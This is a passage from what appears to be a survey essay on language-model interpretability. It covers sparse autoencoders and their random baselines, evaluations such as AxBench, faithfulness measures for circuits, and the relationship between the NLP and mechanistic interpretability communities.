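$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon.$$

With the error included, the model computes exactly what it did before. They then used minimal pairs with singular and plural subjects and estimated each feature's effect from gradients, as in attribution patching. Suppose the plural feature has an activation of 2 on "The keys" and 0 on "The key", and each unit of activation raises the preference for "are" by 1.5. Its estimated effect is then $2 \times 1.5 = 3$.

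The circuits contained features that detect the subject's number, features that carry this information past the intervening words, and features that promote the matching verb form. Lakretz and colleagues had found a similar division of labour among the units of an LSTM. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison favours the features because the circuits could also include error terms, each of which is a whole vector with unknown contents. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

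Marks and colleagues also used features to correct a biased classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the labels for profession and gender were identical. A method like LEACE couldn't separate the two properties with these labels, but a person could read descriptions of the features, decide which ones concerned gender and remove them. After some retraining, the classifier did about as well on a balanced test as one trained on balanced data. This is one of the best arguments for finding features without labels, since the training data had no labels that could isolate gender.

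Features also make it possible to follow a grammatical ability as it develops. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, a paper at ACL 2026, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut used crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several networks at once. Theirs read the hidden states of three checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. The activations $z$ are shared, but each checkpoint $c$ has its own decoder:

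$$\hat{x}^{(c)} = W^{(c)}_{\text{dec}}\,z + b^{(c)}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The same feature can have a different vector at each checkpoint, with a vector close to zero at a checkpoint that lacks the feature. Training a separate SAE on each of the three checkpoints would give three unrelated lists of features. Bayazit and colleagues compared each feature's indirect effect across checkpoints to find when it became important for a task. Some linguistic features appeared during training, some persisted, and others lost their role. For an ability such as recognising irregular plural subjects, the comparison shows which internal features change as well as when accuracy improves.

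### Comparisons with labelled methods

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe SAEs as unsupervised probes that are open to many of the same criticisms as ordinary probes, including the lack of causal evidence. If a researcher already has labels for a concept, an ordinary probe is the obvious alternative to an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on the original hidden states, using 113 datasets. It concentrated on conditions where SAE features might help: few examples, unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts.

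Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that the features can't add information to the hidden state. They could still make learning easier, because a probe trained on ten examples is more likely to find the right feature than the right combination of thousands of numbers. SAE probes outperformed other methods on some datasets, but adding them to the options gave no consistent improvement when the researchers chose the best method for each dataset by its performance on validation data. The features also seemed helpful at first for detecting misleading correlations and mislabelled data, but simpler methods later achieved similar results.

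Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features in Gemma 2 models and generated texts with and without each concept. Detection using the difference between average hidden states reached an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with about 0.70 for SAE features (guessing gives 0.5). Choosing the best feature for each concept with labelled examples raised the SAE score to about 0.92. The low score therefore came largely from features whose descriptions did not match their activity, rather than from a lack of suitable features.

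For steering, a language model scored each output from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89, while adding an SAE feature's direction scored about 0.17. Choosing features by how well they detected a concept made no real difference to the steering score. Orgad and colleagues cite *AxBench* as evidence that prompting and fine-tuning often steer models better than interpretability methods do.

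Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They distinguished input features, which respond to patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. A feature can be active on every mention of music but do little to make the model write about it. They scored features on each property and found that few scored high on both. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, which brought SAEs close to some methods trained with labels.

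This shows that *AxBench* underestimated what SAE features can do. But tripling the score of 0.17 gives only about 0.5, well below the score for prompting. Selecting features for their effect also requires testing them by intervention, so a description of where a feature is active is a poor guide to steering.

### Random networks and random features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A language model then described the features and predicted their activity, much as in Cunningham and colleagues' test. Its predictions scored similarly for random and trained transformers, across several model sizes and layers. Even in a random transformer, hidden states reflect the input tokens, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. A high score is therefore weak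 evidence of what the model has learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. They began with artificial data whose correct features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point a sum of about 20 of them. They then tested whether four types of SAE could recover the directions when given the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

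When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions, and one found only three. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, recovered 99.9%. These results show that the task was solvable and that a fairly good reconstruction can come from the wrong features. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems likely in language, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were the most common ones.

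They then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In the second, the encoder weights did. In the third, each decoder direction could change, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value had to stay at 0.8 or above. The table reports explained variance and causal editing results. Causal editing tests whether swapping features can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. The two columns come from different types of SAE.

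| Version | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The version with the partly restricted decoder also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the usual measures are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

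The comparison with this version is less damaging than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is a learned direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. Gemma's hidden states have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A learned component of 0.6 is therefore large. The encoder was also free to learn when each feature should be active. The versions with fully random parts are stricter baselines, and they did clearly worse on both measures in the table.

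The versions with random components did much better on a probing test that uses only the single best feature for each concept. At one level of sparsity, the version with a random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained version, and the version with a random encoder scored 0.65. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. This result supports the conclusion of Korznikov and colleagues most directly, and it means that finding one convincing feature in a large dictionary is weak evidence.

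### Discovery and narrower dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs themselves, and they suggest that a new type of SAE should beat their baselines by a wide margin. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend a more limited use in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Most of the negative results concern concepts that researchers had already named, such as those in *AxBench*, where labels give other methods an advantage. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows what to label. This argument responds well to the comparisons with probes, but it doesn't address the results with random baselines, because a discovery also has to be more than an accidental match.

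O'Neill and colleagues argue that SAEs perform poorly partly because they have a fixed number of features and, when trained on all kinds of text, use most of them for common, generic patterns. They trained SAEs on hidden states from two Gemma 2 models, using only about 195,000 medical questions and answers as text. These SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google trained on broad text. Their features included "taste sensations" and "infectious mononucleosis", and matched clinical concepts in both automated and human evaluations.

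An SAE should do well in the domain it was trained on, and the synthetic experiment showed that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, so the medical SAEs would be more convincing if they also beat versions with random directions. Restricting the training text also brings back part of the problem Belinkov raised. The researcher no longer has to choose a property in advance but must still choose a subject, and the SAE may miss features that matter only outside that subject.

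## Names, citations and surveys: how the two communities relate

NLP researchers were splitting word embeddings into sparse parts by 2015, eight years before sparse autoencoders became a central method of mechanistic interpretability. Probing, activation patching and steering also have a history in NLP, and some NLP researchers have complained that the newer community rediscovered their methods. The dispute is hard to follow because researchers use the word "mechanistic" in several ways.

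### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish two technical senses and two cultural ones:

- **Narrow technical:** research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, meaning functions by which some internal values determine others on the way from input to output.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or hidden states.
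- **Narrow cultural:** any research from the community that grew out of the Circuits work.
- **Broad cultural:** all interpretability research, especially on language models.

One researcher might train a linear probe to read the subject's grammatical number from hidden states, while another might use activation patching to find a circuit of attention heads that carries the number from "keys" to "cabinet".

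| Sense | Is the linear probe mechanistic? | Is the patched circuit mechanistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | No, because the researcher did not intervene on the model | Yes |
| Broad technical | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Depends on who trained it | Depends on who found it |
| Broad cultural | Yes | Yes |

Only the narrow technical sense separates the two experiments. In the narrow cultural sense, whether an experiment is mechanistic can depend on who ran it. Lakretz and colleagues removed units from an LSTM, followed their stored values and traced the connections between them. This work was mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, but it came from NLP researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe count Marks and Tegmark's probes for true statements as mechanistic interpretability work, though NLP researchers had used the same kind of classifier for years.

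Some researchers define mechanistic interpretability more strictly. Several papers on causal abstraction require a complete causal path from input to output. As Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, this excludes induction heads, which account for only one part of the path. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding a circuit as a separate first phase and reserves "mechanistic interpretability" for explaining what the circuit's components do. By that definition, the patched circuit in the table doesn't count as mechanistic interpretability until someone explains what its heads do.

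Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. But their classification also includes methods that only observe a network, and they note that researchers now often count probing as mechanistic. Readers can therefore infer little about a paper's evidence from the label alone. They learn more by checking whether the researchers intervened on the model, and on which parts.

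### How the label spread

When Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, machine learning researchers paid far more attention to images than to language. At that year's ICML, over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, and researchers were increasingly sceptical of them. Olah has confirmed that he chose the term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency, and in computer vision the two methods really were different.

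The first Circuits post came out in March 2020, four months before the first ACL conference with an interpretability track, according to a timeline Saphra and Wiegreffe showed in a 2024 talk. In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues, now at Anthropic, brought the approach to language models. They defined it as reverse engineering the computations of transformers, much as a programmer might try to recover readable source code from a compiled program. But NLP researchers already studied hidden states, attention heads and neurons, and sometimes intervened on them. They had never relied mainly on saliency, so the contrast that had justified the new term in vision was much weaker in NLP.

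The two groups had little contact at first. Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many had joined the field from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, because they believed that language models posed an existential risk that a better understanding of the models might reduce. Some people in AI safety opposed formal publication because they thought the results could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know about this work. Newcomers to mechanistic interpretability were unlikely to learn about NLP interpretability, since popular guides often began their history of language model research in 2021 or 2022.

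In 2023, as the newer mechanistic interpretability community began to publish at academic conferences, some NLP researchers complained that it was overlooking earlier work. Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, praised a paper on controlling models through their representations but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Ravfogel, who had developed INLP, said that many claims in a post about autoencoders had already appeared elsewhere. Jacob Andreas, another NLP researcher, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

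BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel that year. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, conceded that his colleagues had not engaged much with specialised NLP venues. The ACL's restrictions on preprints had discouraged them, and the ACL has since changed its policy.

Many NLP researchers then adopted the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this largely to money and recruitment. Charities associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and students wanted to work on it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, by contrast, write that academia has not broadly adopted the term. They searched the Web of Science database for publications from 2024 and found only 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning", compared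 with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They acknowledge that such searches miss blog posts, as well as relevant papers that don't use the term.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's history is detailed, but they write from the NLP side of the dispute, and some of the earlier work they cite is their own. They assign papers to a community by the lead authors' networks and backgrounds, so it is unsurprising that the two groups of papers use similar methods. For the 2023 dispute they rely partly on tweets, which show what several prominent researchers thought but not how widely others agreed. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also describe the clash, but they cite Saphra and Wiegreffe's paper, so their account is not independent.

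The two communities were also never fully separate. Belinkov coauthored both the 2020 mediation study by Vig and colleagues and the 2022 paper that introduced causal tracing and ROME.

### Corresponding terms

The two communities use different vocabulary, which hides some of the overlap in their work. Some of the terms below are synonyms, while others refer to methods that differ in important ways.

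| Term | Related term | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic classifier | Probe | Same method |
| Interchange intervention | Activation patching | Same operation, but an interchange intervention usually tests the prediction of a proposed algorithm |
| Resample ablation | Activation patching | Same operation |
| Indirect effect, in mediation analysis | Effect of patching a component | Same experiment, though researchers may measure the effect as a ratio or as a logit difference |
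| Causal tracing | Activation patching | Special case that corrupts the first input with noise instead of using a second text |
| Knockout | Ablation | Same idea, and neither word specifies the replacement value |
| Projecting a hidden state onto the vocabulary | Logit lens | Same operation |
| Shifting a state along a probe's direction | Adding a steering vector | Same kind of change, but the older method adjusts its size for each input |
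| Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoder | Same aim, but an autoencoder computes the activations in one step instead of searching for the best ones |
| Feature, as a property of the data | Feature, as a direction in a hidden state | Same word with different meanings |
| Faithfulness of an explanation | Faithfulness of a circuit | Related ideas with different measures |

Giulianelli and colleagues, for example, called the probes they used to correct an LSTM's verbs "diagnostic classifiers". "Resample ablation" is more confusing, because "ablation" suggests deleting something and "patching" suggests replacing it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use the two terms interchangeably and explain why both make sense. Replacing the hidden state at "keys" with the one at "key" deletes the information about number, which differs between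 the two sentences, and preserves what they have in common.

The word "feature" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In older NLP work, a feature might be a word's suffix, which a researcher chose as input to a classifier. In work on sparse autoencoders, a feature is a direction learned in training, and its meaning may be unknown.

### Two measures of faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated two qualities of explanations that NLP researchers often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. For example, if a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used.

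Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need one. They also reject usefulness as a measure of faithfulness. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, since they'd trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible. But the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model made its prediction.

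One common test is to delete words. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the model's prediction for text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation highlights. Two measures from 2019 are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. This falls to 0.3 without the highlighted words and is 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05. The explanation does well on both, because a good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency score near zero.

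Circuit researchers remove parts of the model instead of parts of the text. For the indirect-object task, the usual measure, as Miller and colleagues describe it, is a percentage:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \cdot \frac{d_{\text{circuit}}}{d_{\text{model}}}.$$

Here $d$ is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the incorrect one. The researcher computes $d_{\text{model}}$ with the full model and $d_{\text{circuit}}$ after ablating everything outside the circuit. The two kinds of test have the same structure.

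| What the researcher removes | When the explanation is a set of words | When the explanation is a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The part identified by the explanation | Comprehensiveness: the prediction should change | The behaviour should disappear |
| Everything else | Sufficiency: the prediction should stay the same | The behaviour should survive, which is what "faithfulness" usually means |

A circuit's faithfulness score is therefore closest to sufficiency, and narrower than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Miller and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg's paper and describe their own measure as fidelity, the similarity between the ablated model's output and the full model's. Jacovi and Goldberg link fidelity to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful because different computations can give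 the same output.

Wang and colleagues point out that if a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough for the task, a researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score while missing half of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from a circuit and from the full model and comparing how the two behaved. A simpler version of their indirect-object circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's logit, was more faithful than their 26-head circuit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. But the simpler circuit behaved very differently from the full model on the completeness test. The 26-head circuit did much better, though a targeted search still found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to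 3.09.

The circuit measure also breaks Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that tests of faithfulness should not use correct answers, because researchers need to explain a model's mistakes too. The logit difference requires a correct name and an incorrect one. This matters little when GPT-2 nearly always prefers the correct name, but it would be a problem on tasks where a model often fails. Researchers can instead compare the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's, which doesn't require a correct answer.

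Miller and colleagues also found that a circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers perform the ablation. They identify six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what value to substitute, and which token positions to change. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all the same choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described a circuit of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads.

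Faithfulness scores also depend on the choice of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections on variants of the indirect-object task. With one automatic discovery method, a circuit found on prompts with two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three people. A circuit found on the "letter" variant scored 0.42 on the two-person prompts, much higher than the circuit found on those prompts. These results come from one method and one circuit size, so they may reflect a poor search more than anything about GPT-2. They still show why a faithfulness score should be reported with a description of the prompts.

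Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation would be strictly faithful, since any simplification loses information. They asked researchers to report how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Circuit scores fit this proposal well as long as researchers state the conditions. For example, a researcher might usefully report that a circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2's logit difference on 15 sentence templates, with mean ablation. That result would not support the much broader claim that this is the circuit GPT-2 uses for indirect objects.

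### Which methods were rediscovered

The claim that mechanistic interpretability rediscovered earlier NLP methods is strongest for probing. NLP researchers had used linear classifiers on hidden states since 2016, and by 2021 they had debated baselines, probe size and causality. Later work on board positions, truth and deception was valuable, but it applied this existing method to new properties.

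The charge is also right about activation patching. In a 2022 guide to the field, Nanda credited the technique to the ROME paper by Meng and colleagues, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to Vig and colleagues and to Geiger and colleagues, both in 2020. Not everyone in the community ignored that work, however. Wang and colleagues described path patching as a generalisation of the mediation analysis by Vig and colleagues, and they cited Geiger's and Geva's work as examples of mechanistic interpretability.

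Steering and sparse autoencoders also had clear precedents in NLP, so the charge is partly right about both. The newer work made steering vectors much easier to obtain and applied sparse dictionaries to generative models on a far larger scale.

In other cases, the two communities made a discovery at about the same time, or NLP researchers made it later. Researchers in both communities described polysemantic neurons in the same year, and the logit lens appeared in a blog post before Geva and colleagues used the same operation in an NLP paper.

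The strongest evidence that mechanistic interpretability contributed something new is its work on circuits with many parts. NLP researchers had already found attention heads with recognisable roles, and Lakretz and colleagues had shown how a few LSTM units work together to handle grammatical agreement. But Elhage and colleagues explained how one attention head uses another's output, and Wang and colleagues extended this to a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. To their knowledge, this was the largest end-to-end attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model.

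Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a weakness in GPT-2. The circuit finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. To test this, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the prediction followed directly from their explanation of how it works.

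In his guide, Nanda defended the field's separate identity on other grounds. He said that it "feels distinct" in its culture, research taste and ways of judging evidence, but he did not give a strict technical definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe object that this leads to inconsistent classifications. For example, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, which uses it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have also returned to gradient-based attribution, the kind of method Olah meant his term to exclude.

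This is a good objection to classifying methods by "research taste", but a less persuasive one to the idea that the communities differ. Taste affects which questions people spend months on. Much of the NLP work measured how a linguistic property affects many sentences or models, while Wang and colleagues studied one behaviour in one small model. They needed tools from earlier NLP work, but to find the circuit, somebody also had to decide that such a detailed account was worth having.

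NLP researchers had predecessors on these questions too. Barez and colleagues describe how Jeffrey Elman tracked changes in a recurrent network's hidden states in 1991 as it read each word of a sentence. During the 1990s, other researchers extracted finite automata (simple rule-based machines) from recurrent networks. That work is arguably a closer ancestor of circuit analysis than most NLP work after 2016.

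Failing to learn from earlier mistakes is a more serious problem than failing to credit earlier work. Zhang and Bowman showed in 2018 why probes need comparisons with untrained networks. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found that a common way of scoring sparse autoencoder features gave similar results for trained and random transformers. Researchers who knew the probing literature had good reason to suspect this much earlier.

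### What NLP researchers cite and use

A separate criticism is that interpretability research, whoever does it, has little effect on how people build models. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested this for NLP in *From Insights to Actions*. They built a network of 185,384 papers, consisting of all papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, and the papers that these cited or that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

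The number of interpretability and analysis papers at the two conferences rose 78%, from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth among the established tracks compared. The papers were also well cited. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year. Most citations came from outside interpretability, though other tracks also got most of their citations from outside their own area.

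The survey found that interpretability research affected how people worked. Among respondents outside the field, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about models' abilities and limits. Only nine of the 138 said it did not affect their work. Most believed NLP would have progressed more slowly without it, but not that progress would have been impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability themselves rated its effect on progress lower than the others did.

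Respondents saw the largest benefits for particular problems. For work on bias, 72% said interpretability was very important, and 63% said the same for work on reasoning. For engineering large language models, 31% said it was not important.

Citations also show that interpretability research has had limited influence on other work. Mosbach and colleagues looked at 456 papers from outside interpretability that the search engine Semantic Scholar had automatically labelled as strongly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. More than a third proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers outside the field were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, even though they tended to cite such work. Influential interpretability papers were most often cited for background.

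So interpretability research changed what many people studied and produced new methods, but it did not drive the most influential models and datasets. Even that may overstate the practical effect of looking inside models, because Mosbach and colleagues defined the field broadly enough to include studies of behaviour. Their examples of influence include training methods that build on datasets for measuring stereotypes and prompting methods that build on studies of which example prompts work best, neither of which requires access to hidden states.

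The study is also a poor guide to mechanistic interpretability as a community. Its starting set left out BlackboxNLP, machine learning conferences and forum posts, though some survey respondents mentioned blog posts. The respondents were not a random sample, and 41.3% were PhD students. The study's data on conference papers end in 2023, when much of the newer community had only begun to publish formally.

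### The actionability debate

Orgad and colleagues read the same evidence more critically. They cite the study to argue that interpretability papers have mostly conceptual impact, since most citations do not credit them with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Mosbach and Geva co-wrote both papers, which differ mainly in emphasis. Even if a third of a strongly influenced group propose new methods, most citing papers may still change nothing.

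They propose judging interpretability research by whether it is actionable, meaning that its insights lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, for purposes beyond interpretability. They assess this on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action, and validation is how well they have tested it. A claim such as "This could help safety research" rates low on both, while a method for removing a particular bias rates high on both if tests show that it works and doesn't damage other abilities.

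They blame the lack of practical results partly on incentives. Conferences accept interpretability papers for new methods without requiring an application, and reviewers may dismiss applications as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 ICML workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable. Access is another obstacle, because most methods require a model's weights, which the companies with the most capable models often keep private.

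Orgad and colleagues also argue that practical success is evidence that an insight reflects how a model really works, but this is only sometimes true, so usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests. They list model editing that builds on Geva's memory view of feed-forward layers among the successes. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, which had motivated the editing method ROME, did not help researchers choose which layer to edit. ROME can change a fact even if the explanation behind it is wrong, much as users can benefit from the misleading highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

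Some researchers reject practical impact as the main standard. Several respondents to the survey by Mosbach and colleagues valued interpretability for its own sake, and one wrote, "Without it, we're not doing science." Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work such as the indirect-object circuit essential, and they don't demand that every project have an immediate use. Their proposal is most convincing for papers that promise practical benefits. A paper that claims a better way to control models should at least compare its method with prompting and fine-tuning.

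Mechanistic interpretability researchers have had the same debate. In 2025 Nanda and colleagues called for a more pragmatic programme, and Orgad and colleagues cite that call among recent appeals for demonstrable results beyond understanding. Barez and colleagues describe pragmatic interpretability as work on safety interventions that researchers evaluate on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problem they care about. They contrast it with ambitious interpretability, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding and is close to what Elhage and colleagues meant by mechanistic interpretability in 2021. A pragmatic researcher can use a simple probe if it works, so this change of priorities also narrows the difference between the two communities' methods.

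### Convergence in 2025 and 2026

Researchers from both communities now write papers together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AI safety organisations, as well as academics such as Geva, Geiger and David Bau, a coauthor of the ROME paper. Elazar, Sajjad and Saphra coauthored the 2026 survey with Barez and others. According to the survey, researchers in NLP and computer vision worked on related questions separately and then increasingly came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

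Even so, the survey's overview of the field separates probing from mechanistic methods, though a later chapter covers probes in detail. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML in 2026 used "mechanistic" more broadly and included work on linear probes.

BlackboxNLP has moved in the same direction. Its *Call for Papers* (2025) already listed mechanistic interpretability alongside older topics such as saliency, probing for linguistic properties and the faithfulness of explanations. The *Call for Papers* (2026) added the evaluation of steering and the use of interpretability to solve practical problems. It no longer mentioned saliency or faithfulness by name, but included a more general topic, studies that test whether analysis methods are valid. Calls for papers show what organisers want rather than what researchers submit, but some BlackboxNLP participants were already working on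 circuits in the 2025 shared task on the MIB benchmark.

The two communities have mixed more slowly at meetings. In their 2024 talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that mechanistic interpretability researchers rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations. Exceptions include the paper on Othello by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg at BlackboxNLP in 2023. Nanda and Geva both helped organise the first ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, in 2024. The organisers of BlackboxNLP 2026 (*The Ninth Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*), planned for 28 October in Budapest, include Belinkov and Aaron Mueller, who led the work on MIB.

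The communities still differ in their publication standards. Barez and colleagues colour-code their diagram of the field to separate formally published work from work without peer review, which is helpful because blog posts have been so influential in this area.

The two communities also differ in why they study models. Barez and colleagues organise their survey around whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Both BlackboxNLP calls invite research that draws on linguistics, psychology and neuroscience, and list simplified or formal languages as a topic, but neither mentions AI safety. An NLP researcher may study how a model handles "The keys to the cabinet" out of interest in language itself, while a safety researcher is more likely to use the phrase as a simple test of methods intended for behaviour such as deception.
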